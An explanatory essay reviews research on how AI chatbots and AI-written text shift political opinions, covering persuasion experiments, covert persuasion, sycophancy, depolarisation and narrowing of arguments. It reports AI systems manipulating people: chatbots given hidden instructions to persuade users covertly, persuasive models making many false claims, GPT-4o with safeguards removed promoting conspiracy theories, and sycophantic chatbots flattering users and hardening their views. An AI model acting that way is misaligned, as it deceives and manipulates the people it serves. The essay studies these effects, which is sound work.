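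A larger problem is that a platform may also affect people who do not use it, and comparing users with non-users would miss this effect. The comparison of older and younger Americans has the same problem. Belén Laspra, a philosopher whom Science Media Centre Spain also interviewed, makes a similar point about X. Only about a fifth of American adults use it, but journalists and politicians carry its content to everyone else.

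If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, people would also change what they post. An activist who gains followers by being angry has little reason to calm down when only a few thousand participants in an experiment see fewer angry posts. If the whole platform stopped promoting such posts, anger might no longer attract followers. The experiments of Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues could therefore underestimate the effect of making the same changes across a whole platform. They could also overestimate it if activists found new ways to attract attention that the algorithm did not classify as hostile.

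In 2024 Brazil banned X nationwide, a rare case of a change that applied to everyone. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) compares the behaviour of politically engaged users before and after the ban and finds that their response depended strongly on which political side they were on. A nationwide ban captures effects that experiments on individuals miss. But there is no randomly chosen group of unaffected Brazilians for comparison, so the ban's effects are harder to separate from those of other events in the country at the time.

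## How far can AI-generated text shift one person's beliefs?

In the feed experiments, researchers changed much of what people saw for months, but participants' opinions barely changed. The amount of AI-generated text in circulation is therefore a poor guide to its influence, since one conversation that someone takes seriously may matter more than many articles that nobody finishes.

How people come across the text also matters. They might spend ten minutes debating a chatbot instructed to change their mind, accept suggestions from a writing assistant that leans one way, or skim an AI-written post. Nearly all the research concerns persuasive conversations, which are probably uncommon in daily life.

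### Conversations meant to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who had started out disagreeing. These figures are points on the scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

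Giving the models personal information about each user added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people worry that chatbots will persuade by tailoring their arguments. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added more, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. In general, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

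Many of those claims were false. When the more persuasive of two versions of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and his co-authors estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. Perhaps a model gets more claims wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly.

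Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to move. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The 2,306 American participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. Trump's supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points in similar experiments, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Massachusetts, the effect on support for legalising psychedelic drugs was above 10 points, presumably because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before, but not about psychedelics.

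In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named themselves, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. Conspiracy theories had seemed likely to be even harder to shift, since many psychologists thought that believers were not much interested in evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why these conversations worked. In one experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, so discussing the theory lowered belief by about 13 points.

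In another experiment, the researchers removed possible causes one at a time. Warning participants that the AI wanted to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version.

The 13-point effect is 0.88 s.d., compared with a few hundredths in the Facebook experiments. The figure is so large partly because only people in the upper half of the scale could take part, so their answers had an s.d. of about 15 points. In a population with an s.d. of 30 points, the same shift would be 0.44 s.d.

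Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a conversation is than text alone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, chatting was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a chat. In the conspiracy experiments, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation. Text alone can therefore produce most of the effect, at least when someone has agreed to read it.

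### Against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human about a policy issue, while a comparison group had a neutral, non-political chat. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

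| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

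In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is the longest follow-up so far, and it suggests that the one-month results overstate how long persuasion lasts.

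Conversations with AI can also lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Participants were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by mobilising existing supporters, with little effect on opinion surveys.

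### Writing assistants that lean one way

A writing assistant may influence people who never intended to discuss their opinions with an AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their responses to a survey afterwards. The survey came at the end of the writing session, so it cannot show whether the shift lasted.

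*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews and 1,290 writing sessions. An assistant that favoured social media mostly suggested ideas such as global connection, while a critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. Writers responded to these ideas instead of starting from their own, and they did not notice the influence. This resembles the argument model of Mäs and Flache, in which people base their opinions on the few arguments they have in mind.

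*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a side experiment that provides some evidence about how long the effect lasts. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. Those who received the favourable account ended up 0.17 s.d. more positive, and the difference was still 0.10 s.d. three weeks later. This was a conversation and not a writing task, so the evidence on writing assistants remains thin. The influence runs in the same direction across the studies, but they provide little evidence about its size or duration.

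### A few sentences in passing

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and they noticed. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could influence people more discreetly.

Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

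Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

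One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such questions. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it.

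The estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations even among people who received the arguments, so the rarity of the arguments does not fully explain why the effect was small. A typical conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. The effect also did not appear to grow from week to week. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

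The tenfold gap probably exaggerates how much weaker the hidden persuasion was, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the time their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in Britain, it would be about 0.14 s.d. after a month, or four times the hidden effect.

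This is the best available evidence on AI text that people encounter in passing, but it comes from a chatbot, so it is indirect evidence about AI-written posts and articles. People may pay more attention to a chatbot they have used for weeks than to a stranger's post, or they may trust the chatbot less once they suspect an agenda. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group did rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

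### Why campaigns persuade less than experiments

Chatbots look very powerful compared with ordinary political campaigns. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on canvassing and other contact by American campaigns, and concluded that the best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

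But the figures for advertising and chatbots are in different units. The advertising figure is a share of votes, while Lin and colleagues' 2 to 3 points are a shift on a scale of support. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump.

The settings differ even more. The professional canvassers in the contest with AI shifted opinions by 6.9 points, far more than canvassers usually do on the doorstep. They were arguing about policies instead of candidates, which helps, but their audience had also agreed to take part and was being paid. A paid chat makes persuasion easier for humans as well as for AI. The contest therefore shows that AI is roughly twice as persuasive as a canvasser when both have someone's attention, but not that it would shift opinions by 13 points in an election campaign.

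In a paid study, the researchers choose the subject, the participant has a reason to keep reading, and nobody else is arguing the other side. At home, people can change the subject or stop reading, and most do not bring up politics with a chatbot at all. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, and 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. Politics, policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one on these subjects about every twelve days, usually with a chatbot that has no instructions to persuade.

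People who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to have the firmest opinions, so the average effect in a paid sample is hard to apply to the people a persuasive chatbot would reach.

### From one person to the average

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people a message reaches and how much of the change lasts. As an illustration, suppose a conversation shifts opinions by 10 points, 20% of people have it, and half the effect lasts. Then

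shift in the average = 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 point

If only 15% of the effect lasts, as in the follow-up after five to ten months, the average moves by 0.3 points.

Repeated use could raise this. Suppose the same 20% have such a conversation every month, each one adds 10 points, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next. Their total shift would eventually be 20 points just after each conversation and 10 points just before the next, so the population's average would move by 2 to 4 points. This assumes that every conversation is equally persuasive. People who have already heard the main arguments may have little left to learn, and the eight-week experiment found no accumulation, though its arguments were much weaker.

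People who never use AI may also be affected by those who do. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. The models still tilted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers then added such edits to Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which people average the opinions they encounter but hold on to part of their first one. In the simplest version,

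opinion that others read = *m* × writer's opinion + (1 − *m*) × *v*

where *v* is the position towards which the AI pulls every post, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, *v* is 80 and *m* is 0.9. The AI turns a post at 50 into one at 53. If people give 80% of the weight to what they read and 20% to their first opinion, they move to 52.4. The AI tilts their next posts too, and opinions eventually settle at 58.6. This total shift of 8.6 points is almost three times the 3 points by which the AI moved the first post. But if people give only 10% of the weight to what they read, opinions settle at 50.3. The model can therefore predict a large shift or hardly any, depending on how easily posts influence readers, which Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure. Levy's Facebook experiment, in which a few dozen extra posts from news outlets barely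 moved opinions, suggests that the smaller shift is more realistic.

Opposing messages can change individuals' minds and still cancel out in the average. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that an AI can be about equally persuasive on either side. They had GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, discuss conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

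A later message can also reverse the effect of an earlier one on the same person. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, a second conversation revealed the deception and corrected the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

Opposing arguments cancel out only if they reach people to a similar extent and are equally persuasive. A company that controls a popular chatbot might have no opponent with equal reach. Persuasiveness can also differ between the sides. When Costello and colleagues told a standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them and raised it by 4.6 points when arguing for them. If equal numbers of people heard each side under that rule, average belief among them would fall by 3.2 points.

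## Do chatbots draw users with different views together?

A campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for one side, but most people use a general-purpose chatbot without such instructions, and millions of people who disagree with them about politics use the same one. Similar answers may bring these users' opinions closer together, as many early writers expected the internet to do, but answers that repeat what each user already believes may leave their opinions as far apart as before or push them further apart.

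### The old expectation in a new form

The journalist Dylan Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that some communication technologies make people's pictures of the world diverge and others make them converge. The printing press led to divergence, because readers could compare more texts and notice contradictions between them. American television news led to convergence. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three similar news programmes. Matthews expects chatbots to resemble television, because companies train them on similar text and they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them some context.

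In his main example, users of X asked Grok whether a video showed a driver trying to run over the immigration agent who had shot her dead in Minneapolis. Grok answered that it did not, which displeased many conservatives reading the exchange. But this was a question of fact, and people may accept the same facts and still disagree about immigration policy.

In March 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch made a similar case for policy opinions in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the extremes. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

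Language models played the users in these conversations instead of people, and the users' opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Burn-Murdoch calculated the effect by averaging each simulated user's first opinion, weighted at 80%, with the chatbot's response, weighted at 20%, as James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026). Under this rule, a user at 90 on a 100-point scale who talks to a chatbot at 60 always ends at 84, however good or bad the chatbot's arguments are.

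Rosen-Birch objects that the experiments Burn-Murdoch cited for the 20% shift used chatbots instructed to persuade, and that they do not support a shift of this size for everyone. This is a serious problem for the claim that chatbots change minds, but less so for the finding about chatbots' political positions, which depends on their responses and not on how far users shift. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. But Burn-Murdoch reports that the nudge towards the centre remained when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings.

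*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, adds two objections. It argues that the survey questions accentuated differences between the parties, so the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, nudging people away from the "extreme" may mean nudging them away from mainstream Democratic opinion. The post also points out that the distribution of opinion still looked polarised after the nudge, but this is compatible with convergence. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the same point, the variance falls by 36% but opinion is still split into two camps.

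### One stance for all, or a mirror

A simple model separates the two possibilities. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its two quantities together. Suppose a chatbot's stance mixes a fixed position with the user's own opinion:

stance = (1 − *k*) × fixed position + *k* × user's opinion

The user then gives the chatbot a weight of *a*:

new opinion = (1 − *a*) × old opinion + *a* × stance

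If two users talk to the same chatbot, the fixed position affects both equally and drops out of the difference between them:

new gap = [1 − *a*(1 − *k*)] × old gap

Suppose Fay is at −45 and Gus is at 45 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they are 90 points apart. The chatbot's position is fixed at 0, and both users give it a weight of 0.1.

| What the chatbot does | *k* | Stance Fay hears | Stance Gus hears | New gap |
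|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the opposite | −1 | 45 | −45 | 72 |
| Takes one stance for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Goes part of the way to each user | 0.4 | −18 | 18 | 84.6 |
| Mirrors each user | 1 | −45 | 45 | 90 |
| Exaggerates each user's view | 1.5 | −67.5 | 67.5 | 94.5 |

The weight *a* determines how fast opinions change, but only *k* determines whether they converge. Averaging guaranteed convergence for Ann, Ben and Cara, but it does not here because the chatbot can take a different stance with each person.

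A chatbot could also mirror each user's view but lean in the same direction with everyone. If its answers were always 10 points above the user's view, Fay and Gus would both move up by 1 point and stay 90 points apart. The average opinion would change without any convergence.

When users choose different chatbots, the effect can be the same as exaggeration. If Fay's chatbot has a fixed position of −60 and Gus's has one of 60, the gap between Fay and Gus grows to 93, even though neither chatbot adapts to its user.

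### Chatbots with instructions to moderate people

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the first row of the table. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 Americans gave their opinions on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and the war in Ukraine. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini then argued against some participants' most extreme opinion, while a control group chatted with it about firefighters. Those who heard counterarguments ended up just under 0.3 standard deviations closer to the middle of the scale than the control group.

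The control group matters because people who give the most extreme answers tend to give milder ones when researchers ask again. By a rough calculation, at least half of the movement towards the middle would have happened even if users had only chatted about firefighters, as the control group did.

The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to users' opinions, but it made a large difference to how they felt about people who disagreed with them. One version was blunt, and another acknowledged the user's view and asked questions. On a feeling thermometer, users of the second version rated people who disagreed with them 0.23 s.d. warmer than the control group did, and 0.55 s.d. warmer than users of the blunt version did. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have reduced issue polarisation while making people colder towards opponents.

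*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) comes close to testing the second and fourth rows. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans chatted for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. One version of GPT-4o was instructed to bring everyone to the middle of a seven-point scale, and the other to make people feel validated in their opinions. The first version cut the gap between liberals and conservatives by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. The second left the gap unchanged, as the model predicts for a mirror. In the model, a 15% fall with *k* at 0 means that users gave the chatbot a weight of about 0.15.

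The effect on people's distance from the middle was still statistically significant a month later. Walter had excluded people who started in the middle, so the figures apply only to those who started away from it. The "middle" was also itself a policy, which was to keep American support at its current level.

In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, people who read a list of the chatbot's arguments moderated their views about as much as people who talked to it. The arguments for the other side seem to matter more than the conversation. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares people who argued with an AI partner to people who did a similar task without AI. Those who defended their own opinion against the AI moved 0.43 s.d. further towards the other side than those without AI. For those who had to argue against their own opinion, the AI made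 no detectable difference, presumably because it was then supplying arguments they already believed.

The effect may also depend on whose side a chatbot appears to be on. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that represented one of the parties. Polarisation fell when the chatbot unexpectedly disagreed with someone from its own party or agreed with someone from the other. The study's measure of polarisation included hostile feelings and beliefs about how far apart the parties are, as well as people's own opinions, so a fall in polarisation need not mean that opinions converged.

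These experiments show that a developer could build a chatbot that brings people's opinions somewhat closer together. They provide little evidence about the chatbots people normally use, which have no instructions to contradict their users or move their views towards the centre.

### Ordinary discussions of policy

The best evidence on ordinary chatbots comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed one of twelve policy topics, which together covered 65 proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

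Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with those from four of Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which people had discussed the same proposals. Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as after the polls. The control group's opinions showed no such pattern, so talking about the policies seems to have caused the shift.

But opinions did not converge. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by about 0.1 after they talked to a chatbot, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The evidence that chatbots spread opinions out is weak, because the difference between the chatbot group and the control group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). There is better evidence that chatbots did not bring the parties together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by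 0.31 points in the polls but rose by 0.03 after the chatbot conversations, which is indistinguishable from no change. A rough calculation puts the confidence interval for that change at −0.13 to 0.19, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the polls.

The results best fit chatbots that reflect each user's views but lean in the same direction with everyone. Average opinions shifted, so people responded to the chatbots, but Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved roughly in parallel. Some people probably responded more than others, which could explain a slight rise in the overall spread of opinions.

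Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference from the deliberative polls, since a chatbot contradicts people less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. Participants in the polls also received vetted briefing materials, questioned competing experts and met the people they disagreed with, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of replacing a human with an AI.

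### Chatbots that agree with their users

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, an early test of chatbot sycophancy, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five models 333 opinions adapted from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. The models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. But most of the models are now obsolete, and a chatbot with fixed opinions would also agree often if most of the tweets matched them.

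Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven newer models on questions about people's own conduct. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to resolve a quarrel and more convinced that they had been right. If two people who have quarrelled each ask such a chatbot about it, both may become more convinced of their own side. The study covered personal disputes, though, and a chatbot may be more cautious about politics.

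In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, elections and vaccines. A language model played users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The effects were strongest with the most extreme users.

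*AI Pandering* probably overstates how much chatbots adapt in ordinary use, because its simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over and to end the conversation with a code word once they had succeeded or given up hope. Someone who asks a chatbot how voter registration works is not trying to change its position.

Burn-Murdoch's result, also from simulated users, is compatible with that of Bisbee and colleagues if *k* is between 0 and 1, although the two seem to conflict. When *k* is 0.4, the chatbot's stance is −18 with Fay and 18 with Gus. It adapts to both, as Bisbee and colleagues found, but each still hears a more moderate view than their own, as Burn-Murdoch found.

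People also give a chatbot more information to adapt to as they use it. Researchers at Penn State studied how five models gave personal advice and explained political topics over two weeks of daily use by 38 people. Context from earlier conversations made four of the five models more agreeable. This weakens Matthews's argument that most people get roughly the same chatbot. His own main doubt about the argument is sycophancy, but he expects it to affect a minority of users who have supplied a lot of context.

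### When agreement makes opinions more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the third experiment looked for the cause by separating chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that simply validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts mainly caused the more extreme opinions, while validation mainly caused people's enjoyment. In the model's terms, praise alone is close to a *k* of 1, while new facts for the user's side work like a *k* above 1. This fits the argument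 model of Mäs and Flache, in which people become more extreme because they hear further reasons for what they already believe.

The sycophantic chatbots in these experiments were instructed to validate people's views, so the results do not establish that an ordinary chatbot has the same effect. An ordinary chatbot may still supply one-sided facts when a user asks for them, for example in a request for the best arguments for a policy they support.

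Whether users notice the tilt also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that has more information than its user and whose objectives are to be accurate and to please them. Users who understand this can discount the predictable political tilt in its advice, but they learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information. Rathje and colleagues' participants resembled the second group, since they regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased.

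### Choosing a chatbot

The same participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and picked them when they had the choice. Likewise, Walter found that people enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the validating one. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to avoid contradicting them, and users who want agreement can look for it elsewhere.

However, disagreement does not necessarily drive people away. Hruschka and Appel found that people were far more willing to talk again to a chatbot that listened than to a blunt one, although both argued against their views. The experiment did not include a sycophantic chatbot, so it is unclear how many people would still choose the listening one if they had that option.

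Some companies already offer openly partisan chatbots, but the label doesn't reliably predict the views users get. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of political quizzes given to five mainstream chatbots and two from conservative social media companies. Arya, from the company Gab, scored at the most conservative end of a Pew Research Center quiz and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored on the left, probably because it relies on another company's search engine.

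Choosing between mainstream chatbots may matter less than choosing a partisan one. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models they tested changed opinions, although Burn-Murdoch placed Grok to the right of the others. If nearly everyone uses mainstream chatbots, the choice between them will do little to make their opinions diverge, but the *Brookings* test did not measure how many people use partisan ones.

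Political attacks can also reduce a chatbot's influence without anyone switching to another chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased. In the model, such a portrayal lowers *a*. If politicians on one side persuaded their supporters to distrust a chatbot that takes the same stance with everyone, only the other side's supporters would move towards that stance. With a *k* of 0, Fay and Gus would end up 85.5 points apart instead of 81.

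### Which value of *k* fits everyday use?

The answer probably depends on what people ask. For a short factual question with no personal context, *k* is likely to be close to 0, because models tend to give everyone similar answers and rarely endorse well-known conspiracy theories. Convergence is most plausible here, though only in beliefs about facts. For an open discussion of policy, a value near 1 best fits the DeliberationBench results. If a chatbot has information about a user's views and supplies facts only for that side, *k* may be above 1. Values of 0 or below mostly require deliberate instructions.

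These values also depend on decisions that companies can change with each version. A researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections suggests in Fortune (2025) that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the user's questions shape the conversation. In the model, this would lower *k* at the start of a conversation, but not necessarily by the end.

Longer studies have so far looked at other questions. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week experiment on a representative American sample, but it concerns close relationships. The two-week Penn State study measured changes in the chatbots, not in their users' opinions. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tested hidden arguments about a single policy. A direct test of convergence would randomly assign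 people to chatbots that either adapt to them or do not, then compare the spread of opinions in the two groups after several months.

Such a test might find little effect in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will continue to follow little political news. Suppose people give a chatbot a weight of only 0.01 in daily life. Even if it took the same stance with everyone and the effects never faded, Fay and Gus would each need about 69 political conversations to halve the gap between them. At one conversation every twelve days, that would take more than two years.

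## Could text from a few AI models narrow the views in circulation?

AI text could affect public debate by changing which arguments people come across, even if it persuades no one. If many people draft their posts and look up facts with the same few models, some arguments may become rare because hardly anyone writes them down any more. The internet gave readers far more sources than they could use, and AI models could undo part of that.

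Homogenisation is a narrowing of the range of ideas, arguments or wording across many people or texts, and it can happen without opinions converging. Suppose 100 people debate school uniforms, 50 on each side, and give 20 different reasons between them. They then start writing with the same model, and every supporter cites only equality while every opponent cites only self-expression. The number of reasons falls from 20 to 2, but the group is still split 50 to 50.

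### Chatbots compared with a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the claims in AI answers are. They sent 27 language models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Software then split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. To measure variety, the researchers used a formula that ecologists apply to species:

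effective number of claims = e^(−sum of *p* × ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of each claim. If a model makes four claims equally often, the result is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, the result is only 2.6.

The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than the search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the shortfall as 18.7%, but that is how much more varied the search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because 40 pages were too few to include all the claims a search could find.

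However, variety rose between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Models were also more varied when they could draw on search results, averaging about 1,600 effective claims instead of 940. This advantage may shrink if AI writes more of the pages that searches return. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, so more capable models will not necessarily close the gap.

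These figures describe what a whole population could see, but hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic. If most people who search click on the first result, they may all read the same page, while chatbot users who word their questions differently get somewhat different answers. The score also doesn't measure quality, since an invented claim raises it as much as a true one.

### Arguments in public debates

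*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about political views than a list of claims about K-pop does. It used 195 New York Times debates, in which several invited writers answered the same question in short essays. The researchers put each question to five models from different companies and picked one representative main argument per model. Within groups of up to five, a main argument counted as unique if no other member of the group made substantially the same one. By that measure, 65.3% of the human writers' arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

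One debate question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that advertising sustains the obsession.

The models' arguments varied more when the researchers asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. 82% of Gemini's main arguments were then unique, a higher share than among the human writers, but only 45% of GPT's were. A typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made.

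Many people tell a model what they think and ask it to write it up for them. Kim and colleagues imitated this by giving each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone. Among people who shared a main argument, 41% of the supporting reasons were unique. When one model wrote on behalf of those same people, about 18% were unique. This resembles the school uniform example, in which people keep their positions but lose their own reasons for them.

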